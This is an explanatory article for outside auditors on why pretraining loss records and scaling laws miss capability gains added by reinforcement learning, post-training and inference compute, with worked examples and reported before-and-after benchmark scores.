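# Why pretraining loss records miss capability gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute

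## What does a pretraining loss record show, and what can be predicted from it?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train in several stages to produce text. In the first stage, pretraining, they train it on a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting its weights step by step so that it better predicts each token from the tokens before it. The pretraining loss is the average error of those predictions. Developers log it throughout the run, and the loss record is that log together with the settings needed to interpret it. The base model is the model at the end of pretraining. Few people use it directly, because developers first train it further, in post-training, and then run the resulting model with time to reason and often with tools.

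An auditor (here, anyone outside the development team who has to check what a model can do) has good reason to ask for the loss record. Every pretraining run produces one, and the final loss follows the scale of the run so regularly that developers have forecast it in advance. It is harder to determine how much the loss reveals about the model's abilities.

### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy loss

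At every position in a text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if the text is "The ferry leaves at noon" and, after "The ferry", a model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.25, "at" 0.5 and "noon" 0.1, the losses are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average, 1.46, is the cross-entropy loss in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per token. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 4.3, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as an even choice among 4.3 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257-token vocabulary used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) would have a loss of 10.8.

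Because the loss is an average, a large improvement on one token barely changes it when there are many tokens. If further training doubled the probability of "noon" to 0.2, the average over the three tokens would fall by 0.23. If "noon" were one token among a thousand, the same doubling would lower the average by 0.0007.

### What the record contains

A loss record consists mainly of a curve of training loss against the number of tokens processed. A reader can convert tokens to compute with the approximation C ≈ 6ND floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Most records also include a curve of held-out loss, measured on text kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for this purpose, and also tested on books, Wikipedia and web pages from other sources. The two curves can diverge when a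 model sees the same text repeatedly and begins to memorise it.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Developers usually raise it briefly at the start and then lower it slowly over the planned length of the run, and the loss at any point depends partly on how much it has fallen. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that if a schedule stretches over 130 billion tokens, the loss at a much earlier point is higher than it would be on a schedule planned to end there. A mid-run reading therefore understates how good a model the same data and compute could have produced. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to use an open OLMo 2 model as a target in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, but it had stopped at 3.9 trillion tokens of a schedule meant for 5 trillion.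 So before taking its scores, they trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate.

Hardware failures and sudden loss spikes also interrupt long runs. Engineers then reload a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and resume, sometimes with a lower learning rate or with a stretch of data skipped. The log holds abandoned segments alongside the one that led to the final weights. Without notes on the restarts, an outsider can't tell which segments were abandoned.

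Loss also depends on how the tokenizer cuts text into tokens and on how predictable the corpus is. A model trained mostly on computer code and one trained on novels can have quite different losses at the same level of skill.

### Scaling laws and the GPT-4 forecast

The pretraining loss record is useful because loss follows a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute, as long as the other factors are not the bottleneck. For a model with N parameters, L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a fitted constant, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. When compute is allocated optimally, its exponent is about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly 11%.

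Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a form that is now more common, using over 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on a finite amount of data. From this formula and two other methods, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's team had recommended increasing model size by a factor of 5.5 and tokens by a factor of only 1.8. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as the 280-billion-parameter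 Gopher. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. The amount of training compute alone therefore does not determine a model's loss or its ability.

Scaling laws are fitted to data and hold only near the conditions of the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes them as local empirical models whose slope can differ between regimes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on the original Chinchilla data and found that its predictions worsened as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the target widened. A law's accuracy also depends on tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They obtained an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of training settings per model size,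 but could see no law when they tried only 4. An auditor who receives a developer's scaling law would want to know how thoroughly the developer searched training settings before fitting it.

Under good conditions the forecast can still be very accurate. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training set. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and the final loss was close to the predicted value.

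OpenAI also tried to forecast one of GPT-4's abilities, solving the programming problems in HumanEval, where the model writes a Python function and automatic tests check it. It extrapolated the mean logarithm of the pass rate from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered the predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published curve is for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest. Leaving out the 15 hardest problems has a technical cause, since a small model that never solves a problem has a pass rate of zero, which has no logarithm. But it also removed the problems that matter most to an auditor worried about new abilities.

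### From loss to task performance

An auditor who infers a model's abilities from its training run takes two steps. The first is to predict loss from compute (or from model size and data), which the scaling laws cover. The second is to predict task performance from loss.

Bhagia and colleagues tested both steps. They trained 16 small "ladder" models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The first step used the Hoffmann formula to predict the loss on each benchmark's correct answers. The second mapped that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, since accuracy starts near chance for weak models and levels off near 100% for strong ones. Training the ladder used about 1% of the compute of the two targets. On four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the prediction was within 2 percentage points for both models,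 and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the error was about 17% of the true score.

The second step rests on the finding that models with equal loss tend to have equal scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with one corpus, one tokenizer and one architecture. When they plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against loss, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curves. Lourie and colleagues, reviewing later work in 2026, accept that equal loss means equal capability across sizes, architectures and even tokenizers, but only while the pretraining data stay the same. They add that one may not know in advance what the shared capabilities are. A loss value is therefore most informative to an auditor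 who can compare it with that of a tested model trained on the same corpus.

Even with a fixed corpus, the curve from loss to score may bend. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Du and colleagues restated this definition in terms of loss. Their models stayed at chance on MMLU, which consists of four-option exam questions, and on GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The bend remained when they rescored MMLU with continuous measures, although critics had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. A series of small runs that all ended above a loss of 2.2 would give a flat line on MMLU, from which the later improvement could not be predicted.

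The scoring does add noise, however. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a benchmark score is computed from a model's probabilities. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer, then divides that answer's probability by the total for the listed options, and finally marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer. After the division, only about 40% did, and the final marking reduced that share further. The correlation weakens because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.03 but raises that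 of a wrong one from 0.01 to 0.04. The question is now marked wrong instead of right, even though the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than before.

The second step often fails. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, rose and fell, got worse or showed no trend. The choice of held-out text also mattered. Measuring loss on program code instead of web text reversed which of two training corpora looked better for a question-answering task. The 39% is a count of individual tasks in one set of experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that better methods may raise it.

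In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fit accuracy directly to compute. They argue that predicting loss first, and then accuracy from loss, compounds the errors of both steps. Their average error on twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points. A one-step attempt by Bhagia and colleagues missed by more than 30 points, but the tests differ a great deal. Krajewski and colleagues used another formula and predicted at most 6.7 times beyond their fitted runs, whereas Bhagia and colleagues' larger OLMo target had roughly 200 times the compute of their biggest ladder run. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead predicts accuracy with a neural network that takes the losses on individual tokens as input. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2 percentage points, 44% below that of the usual curve-fitting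 method. If this result holds up, a developer who keeps only the average loss throws away information that an auditor could have used.

On balance, the second step is accurate to within a few points on familiar benchmarks when the corpus is fixed, the extrapolation is short and the smaller models already score above chance. An auditor can rarely assume all of these conditions hold for a new and possibly dangerous ability. All of these studies except OpenAI's cover only base models.

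### Where the loss record stops

In 2023 the gap between a base model and the finished product could be small. OpenAI reported that the base GPT-4 and the version after reinforcement learning from human feedback did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Producing a model now involves several more stages.

Some developers begin with continued pretraining, in which the model keeps predicting tokens but on a narrower mix of text, such as mathematics. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 small models to follow the effect of each training stage. A one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on worked solutions solved 6% of a set of school arithmetic problems. With continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text before the fine-tuning, it solved 21%. Developers can log the loss during continued pretraining too, but they measure it on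 different text, so the new curve does not simply extend the old one.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers or written-out reasoning. The objective is usually still cross-entropy, but it is computed over a small, carefully chosen set of answers, so its value cannot be compared with the pretraining loss.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model trains on its own attempts. When the reward is verifiable, the model samples several complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and an automatic check, such as a test suite or comparison with a known answer, scores them. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers log a reward curve, such as the pass rate against training steps. When Qi and colleagues applied RL to a 4-billion-parameter model after SFT, its single-attempt accuracy on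 mathematics rose from 22.0% to 27.8%, while its pretraining loss record stayed the same.

Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace how these stages have grown in number in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. The standard recipe in 2022 was SFT, a reward model built from human comparisons, and one round of RL. The recipe for DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) centred on large-scale RL, alternating with SFT. The recipe for DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) began with more than ten specialist models, each trained for its own domain. A single student model then learned to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities on the student's own attempts, so its final weights reflect the specialists' training as well as its own.

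A model's performance can still change after the last training stage, when its weights are fixed. The model may write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts. Both use inference compute, the computation spent on running the model. A scaffold, the software around the model, can give it a code interpreter, a memory and the chance to retry after an error.

A pretraining loss record stops at the base model or, at the latest, at the end of continued pretraining. It doesn't show whether the developer then spent a day or several months on RL, or which tools the finished product has.

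### Attempts, estimates and bounds

How able a model looks depends on how many attempts it gets. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 - p)^k, and so for a single task

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

| Chance per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
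|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The pass@k for a set of tasks is the average of the pass@k values for each task. It can't be calculated from the average pass@1 alone. A model that solves each of two tasks half the time and a model that always solves one and never the other both have an average pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per task the first reaches 99.9% while the second stays at 50%. Studies also differ in how they measure pass@k. Qi and colleagues take pass@1 from a single answer generated without random sampling and pass@16 from sixteen random samples, so the two figures do not lie on the same curve. A high pass@k is useful in practice only when there is a way to identify the successful attempt, such as a test suite.

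Krajewski and colleagues found that pass@k on HumanEval varies in a regular pattern with training compute and k, and that extra attempts help more as training compute grows. Their runs had no RL stage, and adding one may change the pattern.

Test results can support three kinds of claim. A point estimate is a best guess at performance under one set of conditions, such as "this model solves 40% of these problems in one attempt, give or take 3 points". A demonstrated lower bound is a level of performance that a model has already reached. For example, a model that has found a working exploit for a piece of software can do so at least under the conditions of that test, even if it fails in later tests. A capability bound is an upper limit, a justified claim that a model under stated conditions of use does not exceed a given level on a given kind of task.

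Failures are weak evidence for a capability bound. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail 100 times in a row in about 37% of such tests, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The stated conditions therefore have to include the number of attempts, the length of reasoning, the scaffold and any further training a user could add. A loss record can support a point estimate for the base model, with the errors described above. To bound the finished system's capability, an auditor also needs a limit on how much the later stages can add, and the loss record has no data on that.

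## Why does the loss not register what reinforcement learning changes?

The simplest reason is that the loss record ends before RL begins. Even if a developer measured the finished model's loss on the same held-out text, or kept logging a loss during RL, an auditor would learn little about the model's ability. Pretraining loss is an average over all the tokens in a corpus that other people wrote, whereas RL rewards whole attempts and changes what the model itself writes. The number that RL software logs as "loss" is a different quantity, and it doesn't track progress.

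### Averaging over tokens

Every token counts equally in the pretraining loss, but a few tokens can decide whether a whole attempt earns its reward.

Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token solution to a hard problem. Most of the tokens are routine, but 20 are decisive, such as the choice of a method or the sign of a term, and the solution succeeds only if the model gets all 20 right. Before RL, the model has a 0.80 chance of getting each one right, so it succeeds with probability 0.80^20, or about 1%. If RL raises each chance to 0.98, the model succeeds with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%.

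The loss at each decisive token falls from 0.223 to 0.020 nats. The total drop over 20 such tokens is about 4.06 nats, but averaged over the solution's 10,000 tokens it is only about 0.0004 nats per token. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, about 0.4% more pretraining compute would give the same improvement to a base model with a loss of 2 nats. If such solutions made up one token in a thousand of a corpus, the mean loss on the corpus would fall by about 0.0000004 nats per token.

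If changes at the decisive tokens lower the mean loss on an n-token solution by δ, the chance of success rises by a factor of e^(nδ). The same improvement in the chance of success therefore corresponds to a smaller drop in mean loss when the solution is longer.

The example is simplified, because real models can often recover from a wrong step and most problems can be solved in more than one way. Still, measurements on real models show a similar pattern. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it, one using a recipe called DAPO and the other a more conservative recipe called SimpleRL. The team compared the base and RL models' next-token probabilities at every position in the RL models' answers to AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The probabilities were almost the same at more than 83%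 of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

To test how much the remaining positions mattered, the team then let the base model write the answers but drew the next token from the RL model wherever the two disagreed strongly. For SimpleRL, changing an average of 38 tokens per answer, or about 4% of tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the RL model. On AIME 2025, 13 tokens were enough. Matching the stronger DAPO model on AIME 2024 (about 44% accuracy) took 280 tokens per answer, or about 8% of tokens. When the team instead put an average of 29 base-model tokens into each of the SimpleRL model's answers, its accuracy fell back to about 8%, even though most of those tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

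Decisive tokens were therefore more common in these experiments than in the example, where they make up 0.2% of the solution. If the same rise in probability, from 0.80 to 0.98, applied to 4% of tokens, the mean loss on the solution would fall by about 0.008 nats. That is 20 times the drop in the example, but only about 8% more pretraining compute would lower the loss by the same amount.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), by the same team, reports a related experiment. For several pairs of base and RL models, the team replaced the base model's tokens with the RL model's wherever RL had made the base model's choice much less likely. Replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to reach the RL model's accuracy, while random replacement raised accuracy much more slowly. The team attributes the small number of changed tokens to the size of the training signal, which is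 proportional to 1 - p for a token with probability p, so training hardly changes tokens that are already nearly certain.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the same factor appears in ordinary next-token training, and *Sparse but Critical* found that supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than RL did. The source of the text probably accounts for much of the difference. In RL the model samples the text itself, so most tokens already have a high probability, while text from elsewhere contains more low-probability tokens.

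### Measuring on other people's text

*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that standard next-token training uses text from the corpus rather than from the model. Training scores each prediction but doesn't add it to the text the model predicts from. If the model would have predicted the wrong fifth word, it is still given the correct one before it predicts the sixth.

When a model answers a question, each token it writes becomes part of the text it continues from, so an early choice can lead to a completely different answer. RL trains the model on text it has written itself, while the loss on a corpus measures only how well it predicts the next token of text written by someone else.

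RL can even raise a model's loss on the corpus while making the model better. Suppose that, for some kind of question, a quarter of the answers in the corpus show their working and the rest are bare guesses, and that the first word reveals which kind of answer will follow. The average loss on this choice is lowest, at 0.56 nats, when the model's probabilities match those proportions. If RL teaches the model to show its working 98% of the time, because those answers are more often right, the average loss on the same choice rises to 2.94 nats.

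So there are effects in both directions, and the token-level studies don't show which is larger because they measured changes on model-written answers rather than on a corpus. The developer of a particular model can find out which is larger by scoring the same held-out text with the checkpoints from before and after RL. A difference would show that the model's predictions had changed, but neither the size nor the direction of the difference would show how much more the model could do.

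Some RL methods are closer to pretraining. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons before predicting the next token of a text and is rewarded for a correct prediction. Next-token accuracy rose consistently as this training used more compute. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies the same idea to whole segments of text. A test on corpus text can detect some of what these methods change, though the accuracy of a prediction made after reasoning is a different quantity from pretraining loss.

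### One step of RL and its "loss"

Developers also log a loss during RL, but an auditor can't read it as a continuation of the pretraining curve because of how the training algorithm works. One common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely available implementation, describes it step by step.

The model first samples a group of attempts at the same problem, and a checker gives each attempt i a reward R_i, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The software then computes each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

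A_i = (R_i - mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of -0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, then repeats the process with new attempts from the updated model.

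To make this adjustment, the software minimises a loss. Leaving out a safeguard called clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the model, the loss for G attempts is

L = -(1/G) Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_t r_(i,t) A_i

where n_i is the number of tokens in attempt i, and r_(i,t) is the probability of its token t under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. As Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, explains, if the developer makes only one update per batch, these two sets of weights are the same and every ratio is 1. The loss is then minus the average advantage. Because the software subtracted the group mean, the advantages add up to zero, and so the loss is zero however many attempts were correct.

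| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | -0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | -1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | -2.65 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong | 0 |

The model still learns from groups that contain both correct and wrong attempts. The loss is zero at the current weights, but its gradient is not, because raising the probability of the correct attempts and lowering that of the wrong ones would make the loss negative. The next batch comes from the updated model and has new group means, so the loss starts again from zero.

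In practice, the logged loss can drift from zero for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. If the developer makes several updates per batch, the ratios move away from 1. Some versions average over all tokens instead of over attempts, which gives longer attempts more weight. In the example with two correct attempts, if the wrong ones were twice as long, averaging over tokens would give a loss of about 0.25. A developer can also add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, although Hugging Face leaves it off by default.

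In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user of the same software who had this penalty switched on asked why the logged loss stayed at 0.0. Another user worked out that the final loss, about 0.00002, was almost exactly equal to the penalty. The gradients had stayed well above zero throughout, so the model was training.

Not every RL loss stays near zero. The simplest version, REINFORCE, for which Lambert gives code, multiplies the advantages by log-probabilities instead of ratios. Its value depends on the probabilities the model assigned to its successful and failed attempts, so it doesn't measure the success rate either. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an online course on RL, explains that an ordinary loss uses a fixed set of data, but in this kind of RL the data depend on the current model, and the formula serves only to give the right gradient at the current weights.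 Lowering the loss further on the same batch may make performance worse. The chapter says that "the loss function means nothing" and advises readers to look only at the average reward.

Developers therefore track measures other than the loss. Hugging Face's software logs the mean reward, the length of the attempts and how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts per problem, and fitted its forecasts to that pass rate. An auditor would need the reward curve and the problems used to produce it, not only a log of RL losses.

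### Why RL can learn what prediction learns slowly

RL can improve a model with far fewer examples than pretraining uses. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen in a case simple enough for mathematical proof.

Their task is parity, in which the model receives d numbers, each +1 or -1, and has to give their product. A fraction p of the training examples are long and show the running product after each number. The rest are short and give only the final answer. Short examples are very hard to learn from because changing any one number flips the answer, so knowing only some of the numbers doesn't help predict it. Researchers believe neural networks would need exponentially many short examples. Long examples are easy to learn from because each step only multiplies the previous result by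 one more number.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers, the standard type of network for language models, on 50 numbers with p = 0.25. After millions of examples of next-token prediction, the models still did no better than chance under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. But they had learned the long method, which appeared when the researchers sampled answers according to the models' probabilities. About a quarter of these answers were long and correct, and the rest were short guesses, half of them right, for a total accuracy of 62.5%.

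Greedy decoding hid this ability because, after the first token, a model assigned a probability of 0.4 to continuing the calculation and 0.6 to stopping. In general, these probabilities are 2p/(1 + p) and (1 - p)/(1 + p), so continuing is more likely than stopping only when p is above one third.

RL changes this balance quickly. Long answers are always correct and short ones are correct only half the time, so training the model only on its correct attempts doubles the odds of a long answer each round. Starting from 25%, the share of long answers reaches 40% after one round, and greedy decoding then solves every problem. Starting from 1%, reaching that point takes six rounds. In the experiments, RL raised accuracy from chance to 100% with a tiny fraction of the examples used in pretraining, and the answers grew from one token to 50.

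A model trained on next-token prediction reproduces the proportions of long and short answers in its training data because doing so minimises the loss. RL moves the model away from those proportions, so its loss on the original examples rises as it learns to solve the task.

The proof covers a simpler system than the experiments do. The model is a series of linear predictors, and the reward checks every step of the answer. The RL method is STaR rather than GRPO, and it fine-tunes the model on its own correct attempts. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that prediction alone here leaves greedy decoding at chance whenever p is below one third. With RL added, the model solves the task in a number of training steps that grows only polynomially with d, as long as p is not exponentially small. The number of RL rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 - p)/p.

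The theory also assumes that correct worked examples are already in the pretraining data, so it leaves open whether RL can create abilities that the base model lacks. In a multiplication experiment, the models never learned the long method for seven-digit numbers when only 10% of the examples showed the working, and RL could not succeed afterwards. RL on parity could also fail if it started too early in pretraining.

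Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B. They fine-tuned it on school arithmetic problems, only 5% of them with worked solutions, and then applied RL. The model quickly matched the accuracy of one fine-tuned on worked solutions to every problem, then kept improving, with answers that no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suggest that the model was drawing on its pretraining data at that point, but their theorem does not cover this later phase.

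## How much capability now comes from training after pretraining?

Two models built on the same base share one pretraining loss record, so any difference in what they can do comes from later training or from how people run them. In published scores for such pairs, later training added about 5 to 55 percentage points, depending on the test and how much RL the starting model had already had. Most of these scores come from the companies that trained the models.

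### The same base, before and after

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made one of the largest gains on record. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained it by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. According to the company's January 2025 paper on R1, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. Its answers also grew much longer, so it was using more inference compute by the end.

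Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled RL 20 times further for that model than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining had. *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) reports that scores rose from 38.0 for Composer 1 to 44.2 for Composer 1.5 on the company's own CursorBench, from 40.0 to 47.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks in a command-line terminal), and from 56.9 to 65.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual (software problems in several programming languages).

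If nearly all of Composer 1.5's post-training was RL and used only slightly more compute than pretraining, then Composer 1's RL used about 5% as much compute as pretraining. Cursor would then have nearly doubled the model's total training compute for a gain of 6 to 9 points. But Composer 1.5 also writes out its reasoning before it acts, which Cursor calls critical to the model's intelligence, so the scores reflect both the new weights and the reasoning written at inference.

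Composer 2's score of 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 doesn't belong in this comparison because Cursor had switched to another base model and added continued pretraining. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss improved RL results.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published results for a similar pair of models. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained from the same pretrained model as its predecessor, SWE-1.5. The team improved the RL recipe, added many more training environments and scaled their infrastructure to "unlock two orders of magnitude more compute", though the run may not have used all of it. The preview model scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software engineering tasks. The team ran both models with the same scaffold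 and system prompt, and checked that no training tasks came from the test's code repositories.

Cognition then discarded that post-training and started again from the pretrained model, penalising unnecessarily long attempts. *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version did about as well on SWE-Bench Pro as the one before it, while looping and overthinking less. Cerebras, which hosts the model, gives Cognition's scores as 40.1% for SWE-1.5 and 50.4% for the released SWE-1.6. At least three finished models therefore share one pretraining record, and two of them have similar scores but behave differently.

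More RL can still substantially improve a model that has already been trained with it. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) started from Kimi K2.7, an openly available model that its developer, Moonshot, had already trained extensively with RL. They argue that their 12-point gain on Cognition's own FrontierCode benchmark challenges the idea of a "post-training ceiling". Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a smaller gain of 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks, starting from the stronger Kimi K3.

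Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published eleven weeks after the September post, presented another model made from Kimi K3 with RL alone. It scored 50.0 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, compared with 24.2 for SWE-2, and 27.3 on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, compared with 12.1. Both scores more than doubled, so an auditor who had treated SWE-2's results as the limit for any model built on Kimi K3 would have been wrong. Cognition attributes much of its progress in coding to training for general intelligence and long tasks, and says this training also improved cybersecurity skills.

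| Starting model | Later model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 71.0% |
| Composer 1 | Composer 1.5 (same base) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.0% | 47.9% |
| SWE-1.5 | SWE-1.6 (same base) | SWE-Bench Pro | 40.1% | 50.4% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% |
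| SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 (both from Kimi K3) | FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Arctic-SWE model | SWE-bench Verified | 47.4% | 62.0% |

The rows use different tests, so their gains don't measure the same thing. A 10-point gain can also mean more on a test where the best models score 50% than on one where they score 90%.

The last row comes from *Arctic-SWE*, by the research team at the data company Snowflake. It is the most carefully controlled of these studies because the team fixed its training recipe first and then varied only the data. *Arctic-SWE* found that nearly a third of the software tasks in three public training sets would accept a wrong solution. After RL on the filtered and repaired tasks, the same four-billion-parameter model reached 65.0%, passing the nine-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored 56.2% before this training. An auditor would be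 unlikely to predict that order from the two models' pretraining records.

### RL compute as a share of pretraining compute

Developers rarely publish scores for both a base model and the finished product, so an auditor might instead ask what share of training compute went into post-training. That share has grown quickly. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development.

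Khatri and colleagues put the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. They also report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining budget.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a SemiAnalysis report, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google had used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They believe Google raised the amount for Gemini 3.

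The highest shares come from Cursor. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that after users discovered Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base. For Composer 2.5, the website Build Fast with AI describes a Cursor chart that attributes 85% of the compute to Cursor's own training and 15% to the Kimi bases.

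| Model | Later training relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most models before September 2024 | about 1% | outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 3.75%, RL only | researchers' figure, in GPU-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | under 5% | analysts' estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | over 10% | company claim, by cost |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | over 100% | company claim |
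| Composer 2 (March 2026) | about 300% | company claim, includes continued pretraining |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | about 570% | second-hand account of a company chart |

Cursor's figures don't show that the largest developers have reached such shares. For Composer 2 and 2.5, Cursor started from a finished open model instead of pretraining its own, so its whole budget went to further training. Some of that training was continued pretraining rather than RL.

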